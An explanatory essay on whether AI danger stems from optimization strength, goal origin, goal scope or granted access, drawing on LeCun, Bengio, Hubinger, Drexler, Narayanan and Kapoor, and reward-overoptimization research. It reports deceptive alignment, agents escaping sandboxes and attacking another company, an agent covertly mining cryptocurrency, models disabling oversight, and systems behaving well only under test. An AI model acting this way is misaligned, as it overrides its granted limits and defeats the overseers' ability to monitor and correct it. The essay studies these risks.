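*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents its approach as a route to systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The approach relies on a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a person can specify a target state, and an optimization procedure then looks for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. The plan must also respect guardrails. According to The Decoder, LeCun's examples range from subservience to humans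 and empathy to rules against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these hard-coded goals to animal instincts, though engineers rather than evolution would supply them.

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. LeCun objected in a post, reproduced in the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. LeCun wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

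The two positions are closer than the post suggests. Bengio's Scientist AI proposal centres on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its developers would still train it toward an objective, accuracy, but would avoid rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio conceded that he could have explained this better, and said that developers could build an agent from the predictor by asking it how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. LeCun's planner works similarly, and its world model also learns by prediction. In both designs, people state the goal openly.

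Both designs also depend on predicting harm correctly, and stronger search makes this harder. Suppose a planner's model wrongly rates one dangerous plan as safe for every million plans it considers. A planner that considers a thousand plans will probably never come across one, but a planner that considers ten million will find about ten on average, and it will choose one of them if breaking the guardrail helps with the task. An explicit goal lets people inspect what the system is aiming at, but it doesn't remove the effect of optimization strength.

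LeCun and Bengio also disagree about the agent incidents of 2026. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. LeCun told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This seems to conflict with LeCun's February claim that language models have no objectives. The two statements are consistent only if an instruction typed to a language model is not an objective in LeCun's sense, because nothing in the model's design forces it to pursue that instruction and nothing else.

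### The paperclip maximizer as a training accident

In Bostrom's factory version of the paperclip story, the AI's owners want paperclips. Yudkowsky has said that the example originally had a different point, which is described in *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum he founded. In his version, the AI's makers give it some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks completely arbitrary to people. It might value a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. The entry's title uses "squiggle" so that readers don't assume a factory ordered the objects.

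Both stories end with the same ruined planet, but they require different precautions. The factory's owners needed to write a better goal. That would not have helped in Yudkowsky's version, because the machine never adopted the goal its makers wrote.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on a measure its developers chose, which the paper calls the base objective. The network that scores best may itself run a search, comparing possible plans against an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal goal a mesa-objective. The usual comparison is with human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about food, love and status, and who use contraception.

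Training adjusts a network according to its behaviour, so it can't separate two objectives that produce the same behaviour. The paper describes an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the researchers then paint the doors blue and add red objects to the mazes, an agent that learned to reach something red will head for those objects, with all the navigating skill it gained in training.

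Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its objective. The network would need to have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training is selecting for something else, and expect the threat of modification to pass eventually. Meeting these conditions requires considerable capability, so in this case strength helps a bad goal survive training as well as magnifying its effects.

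The paper separates two gaps that the argument from strength tends to treat as one. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what people want and the measure they train on, and inner alignment concerns the gap between that measure and what the network learns to pursue. A program that directly optimizes a written objective can have only the outer gap, while a trained system can have both, which is a reason to expect trained-in goals to be worse on average. But the errors don't have to add to each other, since training may also supply ordinary decency that the user's instruction left out, as with the agent that books gym classes.

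The coin-collecting agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. In CoinRun, the platform game they used, the coin was usually at the far right of each level. After the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters on its way to the end of the level, often running past the coin. The agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal, whereas a clumsier agent would have failed by falling into a pit.

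In another of their games, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use. Gathering keys had begun as a step toward opening chests, but training had apparently made it a goal in itself. This bears on the rule that a subgoal inherits the origin of the goal it serves, because training can lead an agent to pursue the subgoal independently of that goal.

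These experiments did not show that the agents ran an internal search like the one Hubinger and colleagues describe. A simple habit of moving right would explain the CoinRun result just as well. Placing the coin at random in even a few percent of the training levels also made the failure much less common, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which coincidence had misled the agent.

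Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that nobody can predict what much more powerful AI systems will end up wanting, because companies grow these systems rather than design them in detail. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which helped our ancestors find energy-rich food and now leads people to buy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy in it. An observer who knew only what evolution had selected for would not have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own trained-in preferences in equally odd ways, and to have no use for humans.

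The comparison with evolution is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because developers can test a system, examine its internal workings and retrain it, whereas evolution involved no checks on what creatures wanted. These checks may still miss a system that hides its goal, so the disagreement is partly about how good the checks will be.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the way developers train AI will give it the wrong goal, and that superintelligence would make a wrong goal fatal. Their argument is compatible with the more careful version of the redundancy reading, because the training history is evidence about a goal nobody knows.

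### Bengio on goals that nobody specified

Bengio has developed the concern about trained-in goals further at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) suggests that the root cause of worries about misaligned AI is learned implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not explicitly specify. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts this with explicit agency, where engineers put a model in a visible loop with instructions to keep working until a task is done. LawZero worries about uncontrolled or dangerous agency in a system that can also do significant harm, and does not regard agency itself as exactly the problem.

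Bengio traces goals that nobody chose to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate human writing, and because the writers had goals, it also learns how people pursue them. Self-preservation is a common theme in that writing. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that earned rewards more likely. Some of the rewards depend on the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or mislead. After training ends, the system keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. Strength also matters in this account, because Bengio expects larger models with longer training to search better for ways to achieve their goals, which could make the resulting misbehaviour more severe.

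Some of LawZero's evidence supports this better than the rest. LawZero reports that an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba opened a hidden connection out of the company's network and used its computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Mining cryptocurrency looks like a goal nobody specified. LawZero also cites tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and some of the models disabled the mechanisms that oversaw them. There, people had assigned the main goal, and disabling oversight was a step toward it. Omohundro's account of AI drives would predict this behavior in any strong system, whatever the origin of its goal.

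Bengio and colleagues try to show that training a predictor differently would prevent implicit agency. The training data would distinguish what people have said from established facts. A sentence in which someone announces a plan would then be evidence about that person, and the predictor would have no reason to adopt the plan. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence-invariance. Before an answer is released, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the risk of harm and withhold the answer if that risk exceeded a threshold.

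To get a harmful plan past this guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose, as a simplification, that the plan needs 20 wrong answers and that each one independently has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring. The chance of getting all of them is:

(1/10)²⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

A training process that rewarded the plan's success would push all 20 errors in the same direction, so multiplying their separate chances would give the wrong answer. The paper's proof is more general but relies on the same contrast, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare before training and that training has no systematic tendency to find them. The paper lists requirements for marking up the data but gives no finished algorithm, which leaves some of the hardest engineering undone. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in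 practice or arrive in time to matter.

If the argument works, two systems could predict equally accurately but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because people trained them differently. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with the classical worry that more capability means more risk from misalignment. The argument is a good objection to equating optimization strength with capability. But the predictor has little optimization strength, because it does not push the world toward any outcome. It gains that strength if someone adds a goal and lets the system act on its answers.

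Bengio accepts that a goal people assign can be as bad as one that training produces. The paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio told Wiblin that someone could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself, and that this would be "equally dangerous". This is also consistent with the more careful redundancy reading. Bengio cares about origin because current training keeps producing goals that nobody chose and that developers may not notice.

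### Machines that could reconsider their goals

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig challenges the assumption that an AI would keep whatever final goal it starts with, which most writers who worry about paperclip maximizers share. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human guidance, but philosophers generally use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to decide one's own goals or principles. Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, and by the same reasoning no rational machine would use that capacity to change its final goal, because a paperclip maximizer that switched to writing poetry would make fewer paperclips.

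Totschnig objects that this treats a goal as separate from the machine's understanding of the world. A goal is always about something, and learning more about that thing may change what the goal means or whether it makes sense. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example in *Life 3.0* (2017) of an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If the AI concludes that souls do not exist, every possible future gets the same score, and the goal gives it no basis for choosing what to do.

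This makes it plausible that some goals will change, but some goals are much more fragile than others. Paperclips would still exist after almost any discovery in physics. The example also gives no reason to expect the replacement goal to be better. An AI that stopped believing in souls might then pursue human welfare or something worthless.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two meanings of intelligence. The claim that AI will surpass humans and escape their control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on whether making paperclips is worthwhile. If the machine has only instrumental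 intelligence, they see no good reason to expect it to outclass humans in the way the argument needs.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that the standard argument still holds despite this distinction. A machine may be able to think about ethics without being motivated to act on its conclusions, just as a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong. Bostrom's thesis also uses a narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A system with enough of that skill could outmanoeuvre people even if it never questioned its goal.

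Häggström's reply seems right about a machine with a single fixed goal, because such a machine has no other standard by which to judge that goal. People can reconsider their goals partly because they have many values and can use some to criticize others. A language model that has absorbed many human values might be able to do something similar. The argument that an AI could reconsider its goals is therefore stronger for such a model than for the paperclip maximizer, but it depends on which values the model acquired in training.

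Whether reconsideration would make a system safer also depends on how often it would replace a good goal with a bad one. Let *q* be the chance that the original goal is bad, *r* the chance that reconsidering corrects a bad goal, and *s* the chance that it spoils a good one. Reconsideration lowers the chance of ending up with a bad goal only if:

*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *s*

Suppose that one assigned goal in ten is bad and that reconsidering would correct half of the bad ones. Reconsideration would then help only if it spoiled fewer than about one good goal in 18. If nine in ten were bad, it would help even if it spoiled every good one. Reconsideration could therefore help more when more of the assigned goals are bad. But many people who doubt that anyone can state a safe goal, including Yudkowsky, also expect it to correct only a tiny share of bad goals, since they believe that very few of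 the goals a machine might settle on are good for humans.

Müller and Cannon disagree with the strength view because they think the kind of intelligence a machine would need to escape human control might also lead it to question a destructive goal. They still accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. Strength also matters in Totschnig's argument. If a powerful system can change its goals, its original goal is less useful for predicting what it will do, and the more powerful the system is, the more serious the consequences of a change for the worse.

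## The case that goal scope and granted access matter more than either

Some writers think the danger depends less on a system's strength or the origin of its goal than on how much of the world the goal covers and what people have allowed the system to access. Arguments about strength and origin mostly assume a system with a worldwide goal and enough access to pursue it. A system whose goal covers one job on one afternoon has little reason to seize anything, however able it is, and a system with no connection to anything important can't do much to pursue a bad goal.

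### Tasks with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, such as translating texts or designing machine parts, and sees little practical need for a single agent with open-ended plans. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as producing a limited result with limited resources in limited time.

Drexler thinks that optimizing a system harder for a bounded task tightens the constraints on it, contrary to a common assumption. Abilities that the task doesn't need use resources, so developers who optimize for the task will remove them. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Scheming also takes computing time and information, and Drexler writes that well-optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

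The argument also applies to what a finished system does, if its objective meets two conditions. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, so that the system gains nothing from distant or far-future effects. The system might still cause such effects by accident, so the objective must also penalize resource use and unintended effects on people. Stronger optimization would then reduce the side effects.

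Suppose a company uses an AI system to design a bridge and scores the design from 0 to 1. With *n* computers, the system reaches a score of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the first computer adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, and so on. If there is no penalty for using computers, one more always improves the score a little, and the system has a reason to take every computer it can get. Now suppose the company deducts 0.01 for each computer. The sixth adds 1/64, which is more than the deduction, but the seventh would add only 1/128, which is less. A perfect optimizer therefore stops at six, while a poor one might stop too early or too late.

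Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends on Friday, and it would then have little reason to gather resources for the following week. This is a good reply to the claim that almost every possible goal is dangerous in a strong system, but it doesn't show that the systems people build will have safe goals.

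Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also worry about goals of broad scope but are less hopeful that developers can avoid them. They argue that training could give a system goals that carry over to situations unlike any it was trained on, and that the system could pursue those goals by seeking power. Drexler's limits apply to the tasks people assign, such as finishing a bridge by Friday, but a tendency to look successful that the system learned in training would persist after the task ended.

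Drexler's forecast has also held up only in part. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an EA Forum post published more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that he neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's route, but the language model behind a translation service today can usually do both. Missing skills can't keep such a model safe, so the limits have to come from its goal and its access. Drexler had allowed for part of this, since the report also argues that a system with broad knowledge of the world can still perform a narrow task.

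### Capability and power

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human bodies and brains have changed little since prehistory, but technology now lets people alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons of intelligence obscure this, and that AI's effects should be judged by its power.

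Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as having two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering. They include giving a program only the access its task requires (least privilege), stopping a system when it crosses a safety threshold (circuit breakers), and designing systems so that people can undo their actions.

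Optimization strength is closer to this idea of power than to capability, because it depends partly on what a system can affect. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore denying that cleverness alone would let a system steer the world, not that a system able to do so would be dangerous.

They make the same objection to the paperclip maximizer, which they say assumes that people would let a machine make consequential decisions before it had proved reliable on less important ones. They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and would not put it in charge of a factory. They see a similar filter among self-driving car companies. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was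 set to close in 2025. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only four companies, in an industry where regulators could take a dangerous car off the road.

A good record is also better evidence against some faults than others. A robot that makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred tasks has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting through a thousand tests without one, so a clean record nearly rules out a fault that frequent. But a robot that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would pass all thousand, and its owners could learn nothing from its record about how it behaves otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help developers detect it, but their filter can work only as well as that detection does.

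Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same view to policy in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a response to a writer who thought AI's unpredictable new capabilities justified restrictions on what companies may release. They preferred resilience, meaning better protection for whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage. But they discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and that reluctance is a problem for a position that relies so heavily on defences outside the AI system.

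### Engineering failures and talk of intent

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a sharper version of this criticism after the break-ins of July 2026. She called headlines about machines going rogue the wrong story, because OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from attributing autonomy or intent to its models, since this excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, likewise argues that the agents' behaviour reflected poor scoring and monitoring, and that talk of malice diverts scrutiny from technical mistakes.

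In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues that the evidence points to a company that disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, with no outside oversight. She therefore advises that "Congress should regulate the door." She expects lawmakers who believe the problem is an overpowering machine to demand a switch to turn it off instead.

Khlaaf is right that a company's responsibility does not depend on whether its software has intentions. But weak containment explains only part of what happened. Klonick reports that the models found a previously unknown weakness in another company's software. A much less capable model would probably have stayed inside the same environment. The engineering and the model's ability both affected the result, and safer engineering or a safer model could have changed it.

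Khlaaf's claim that good practice would have prevented the incident is also hard to extend to every future test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that even flawless management cannot prevent all accidents in highly complex systems. The argument fits this incident rather badly, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards, but it does give a reason to doubt that careful companies will always avoid accidents.

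The same commentary describes an accident from November 1988 that supports the case for access better than anything from 2026. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer to measure the size of the network. Because of a bug, it spread far faster than he expected and overwhelmed the machines it reached. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A person had given the program a harmless purpose, and it had almost no intelligence by today's standards. It did so much damage because thousands of machines would run it.

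Language models with this kind of access can also make mistakes of their own. *Agents of Chaos* examines OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging channels and a lasting memory. The paper warns that greater autonomy and access can turn a small misunderstanding into an irreversible action on a computer system, even if the model is good at isolated tasks.

### Engagement-ranked feeds

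The social media feed is the most familiar system with great reach and little autonomy. A program estimates how likely a user is to respond to each post, turns the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. The company chooses which responses count and how much. Engagement is therefore a proxy the company assigned for whatever it hopes users will get from the service.

Suppose a program ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and appears first. Without any political opinion or plan to upset anyone, the program ranks the insult higher because an irritated reply earns the same 10 points as a friendly one.

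A system's reach is distinct from the difficulty of each choice it makes. Picking the top-scoring post out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimization, whether the service has ten users or a billion. Adding users doesn't make the program more capable, but it multiplies the consequences of a badly chosen weight. The distinction is less clear if the outcome is everyone's feed taken together. Making the best choice for each of a billion users then takes 10 billion bits, so the measure of optimization strength includes much of the system's reach.

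Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* cites YouTube radicalization as an example of the danger from AI systems that pursue objectives that seemed reasonable when programmed, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe research on the effects of social media as inconclusive and contested, partly because it is hard to tell which harms a feed caused. People choose whom to follow and what to post, so an unpleasant feed may reflect those choices as well as the platform's ranking.

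Small effects add to the difficulty. If a ranking rule seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 100,000 people on a service with a billion users. An experiment that tested the rule on 1,000 people would find, on average, a tenth of one case. Researchers could more easily detect a slight average change in mood or political feeling, but they would then have to judge whether it matters across a whole population. A small measured effect is therefore compatible with serious harm to a small fraction of users, though it isn't evidence of such harm.

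Narayanan and Kapoor say their usual safeguards have arguably fallen short for social media. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations, market forces did not align revenue with public benefit, and regulators acted slowly. People can usually trace a self-driving car crash to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately, but a feed's failures are much harder to see. A feed may even have an excellent record by the company's own measure because it reliably produces the engagement it was built to produce, so a record of reliability protects people only if it tracks the right outcomes.

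Feeds also show how a change in a goal's time span can widen its scope. A program rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by influencing what the user will enjoy next month. If its developers instead reward it for total use over a year, it could gain by gradually changing the user's tastes, even with the same access. Drexler saw a related risk in XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible, and listed the absorption of human attention among the dangers of systems that interact flexibly with people.

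### How narrow tasks outgrow their limits

Defenders of the strength view can reply that a narrow goal does not guarantee modest methods. In the bridge example, the system stopped at six computers because each one reduced its score. If the company deducts points only for computers it pays for, stolen computers don't lower the score, and the system again has a reason to take as many as it can. A weak system might never find this loophole, while a strong one probably would. The July 2026 break-ins also began with a narrow task.

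Drexler's second condition, about the cost of side effects, is much harder to meet than the first. Setting a deadline for a task is easy, but listing everything the system should avoid damaging is hard for the same reason as stating a complete goal. Drexler proposes training separate models to predict what people would approve of, and using them to flag or restrict a system's actions. These models might catch an obvious theft, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of their predictions as well as on the limits of the task.

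Access can also grow beyond what people granted. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes agents that reached far more than their starting permissions covered. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test. Alabi thinks developers should reassess a long-running task whenever the system gains a new capability, and decide again which tools it may use and whether it should continue.

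People may also hand over more access because their rivals do. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* gives the usual reasoning that once AI systems make better strategic decisions than humans, an organization that waits for human approval will fall behind one that doesn't. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) add that races between developers create pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Drexler disagrees about what competition rewards, arguing that a set of bounded services can deliver the results companies and armies want without an agent that has open-ended goals. That may hold for designing a spacecraft, but it is less convincing for a contest where speed decides the winner, because each pause for a human decision gives the other side time.

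AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that caution will slow the transfer of power. To explain why institutions adopt such systems slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over official tools, individual doctors started using ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that a general-purpose system can spread without formal approval, but weaker evidence that people are giving up control, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still decides on the treatment.

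AI Futures Project also doubts that restricting access will work for long. It values such controls while AI systems are near human ability, mainly because they buy time. For a much more capable system, it compares them to the passwords and locks of an intelligence agency, which needs them but also has to find out whether its own staff are working for the enemy. If this is right, limits on access become less useful just as the system's propensities become more important. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can use AI for defence too, so the gap between the system and the people controlling it need not grow as wide as the comparison suggests.

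### Whether scope and access are rivals to strength

Sorting some familiar systems by their goals and their access helps to show what strength adds.

| | Little access | Great access |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Chess program | Engagement-ranked feed |
| Broad goal | ChaosGPT | Paperclip maximizer |

Making the chess program stronger changes nothing outside the game. But a much stronger system with ChaosGPT's instructions might have found passwords, money or willing helpers, and so moved itself into the right-hand column. A company put the feed in that column from the start.

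Access therefore has two sources:

access a system can use = access people grant + access it gains for itself

People can grant a great deal of access to a very weak system, as the owners of networked computers did unintentionally in 1988. Granted access can therefore be a source of danger separate from strength, and ranking systems by ability alone would miss some dangerous ones. But the access a system gains for itself depends heavily on its strength, as well as on how well people have secured whatever it might try to reach. Treating the permissions it was granted as a fixed limit would therefore underestimate a strong system.

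Unlike access restrictions, goal scope affects whether a system has any reason to seek more access. The bridge designer with a full list of costs stops at six computers even if a thousand are unguarded. Narrow scope can therefore keep a strong optimizer safe even when it could get around restrictions on its access. But this works only if the goal the system actually pursues has the same limits as the written task.

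Scope is part of a goal, so the careful version of the redundancy claim already takes it into account. Adding access to what is given on both sides produces:

P(harm | strength, goal, access, origin) = P(harm | strength, goal, access)

Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this equation while rejecting the paperclip story. They would worry equally about two systems with equally broad goals and equal access, whether a person or a training process supplied the goals. Origin would still be useful evidence about scope, because anyone can check whether a written task has a deadline and a budget, while a goal learned in training has no stated limits to check.

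## Does pursuing the same goal harder make the result worse?

If the strength view is right, a system that pursues the same goal harder, with the same access, should eventually produce worse results. Mathematical models and experiments partly support this. Extra strength usually helps at first, but later results depend mostly on what the goal leaves out and how large its rare errors are.

It also depends on what "worse" means. Theorists usually compare a system with the best possible result, which doesn't separate a mild disappointment from a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The baseline value is how good events would be, by the designer's standards, if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is how good they would be if they had nothing to do with what people want, as in a world arranged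 at random. The degree of catastrophe depends on where the result falls between the two, which suggests a fraction:

degree of catastrophe = (baseline value − value achieved) ÷ (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might achieve 99.9, a loss of 0.1%. A system that undoes most of what people have built might achieve 10, a loss of 90%. A system that achieves 110 has done no harm, even if 200 was possible.

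### Goals that omit something valuable

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something from a stated goal leads to loss. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on that goal indefinitely.

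Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four scores. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal. With an invented starting point, and assuming that no score can fall below zero, the system might take the following path:

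| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4 | 17.4 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the path helps because the service began with too little of what the goal includes. After that, each gain in revenue or engagement quality reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth. The score on the goal rises throughout, so designers who watched only that score would see no sign of trouble.

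Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete goal of this kind eventually pushes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must produce a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute that the goal omits must be able to fall far enough. The recommender in the table doesn't meet the second condition because its scores can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. If the service had started with a revenue score of 10 and zero on everything else, the same end point would have been an improvement, from 10 to 14.1.

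The model also includes two ways to avoid this outcome. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain on the goal is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the goal to cover whatever they care about most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the goal. For example, the recommender's designers could have revised its goal at the midpoint.

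The first remedy has the same problem as Drexler's penalty for side effects, because it has to cover things that nobody listed. The second requires a robot that lets people revise its goal, and Omohundro's argument about drives is a reason to doubt that a strong system would. Still, in the theorem, the harm comes from combining strength with a goal that nobody updates, which is a narrower claim than that strength makes almost any goal dangerous.

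### Picking the best of many answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often use a reward model as a proxy for human judgment. They train it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to write answers that it scores highly. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They could then optimize answers against a small model and use the large model's score as the true reward.

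The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this shifts the model's behaviour with a distance, *d*:

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The logarithm is the natural one. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The true reward closely followed a simple curve:

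true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a reward of 0 is the average for the model's answers without selection. Choosing the best of *n* answers typically gives one from roughly the top 1/n of the answers the model could produce, which amounts to about log₂ n bits of optimization.

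| Answers to choose from | Optimization in bits | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 7.2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The result here is best with about 147 answers. Going from 147 to a million loses most of the gain but still beats no selection. Selection does worse than taking the first answer only beyond about 24 million answers, so on this curve the system becomes less useful long before it becomes harmful.

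Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimize, and that a formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning describes them well.

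In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared how language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, over-optimize a proxy. The larger model wrote better answers, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy's score and the true reward was about the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A comparison of two sizes is slim evidence, but it suggests that the amount of selection mattered more than the ability of the model writing the answers.

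How much selection is too much also depends on how well the proxy captures people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

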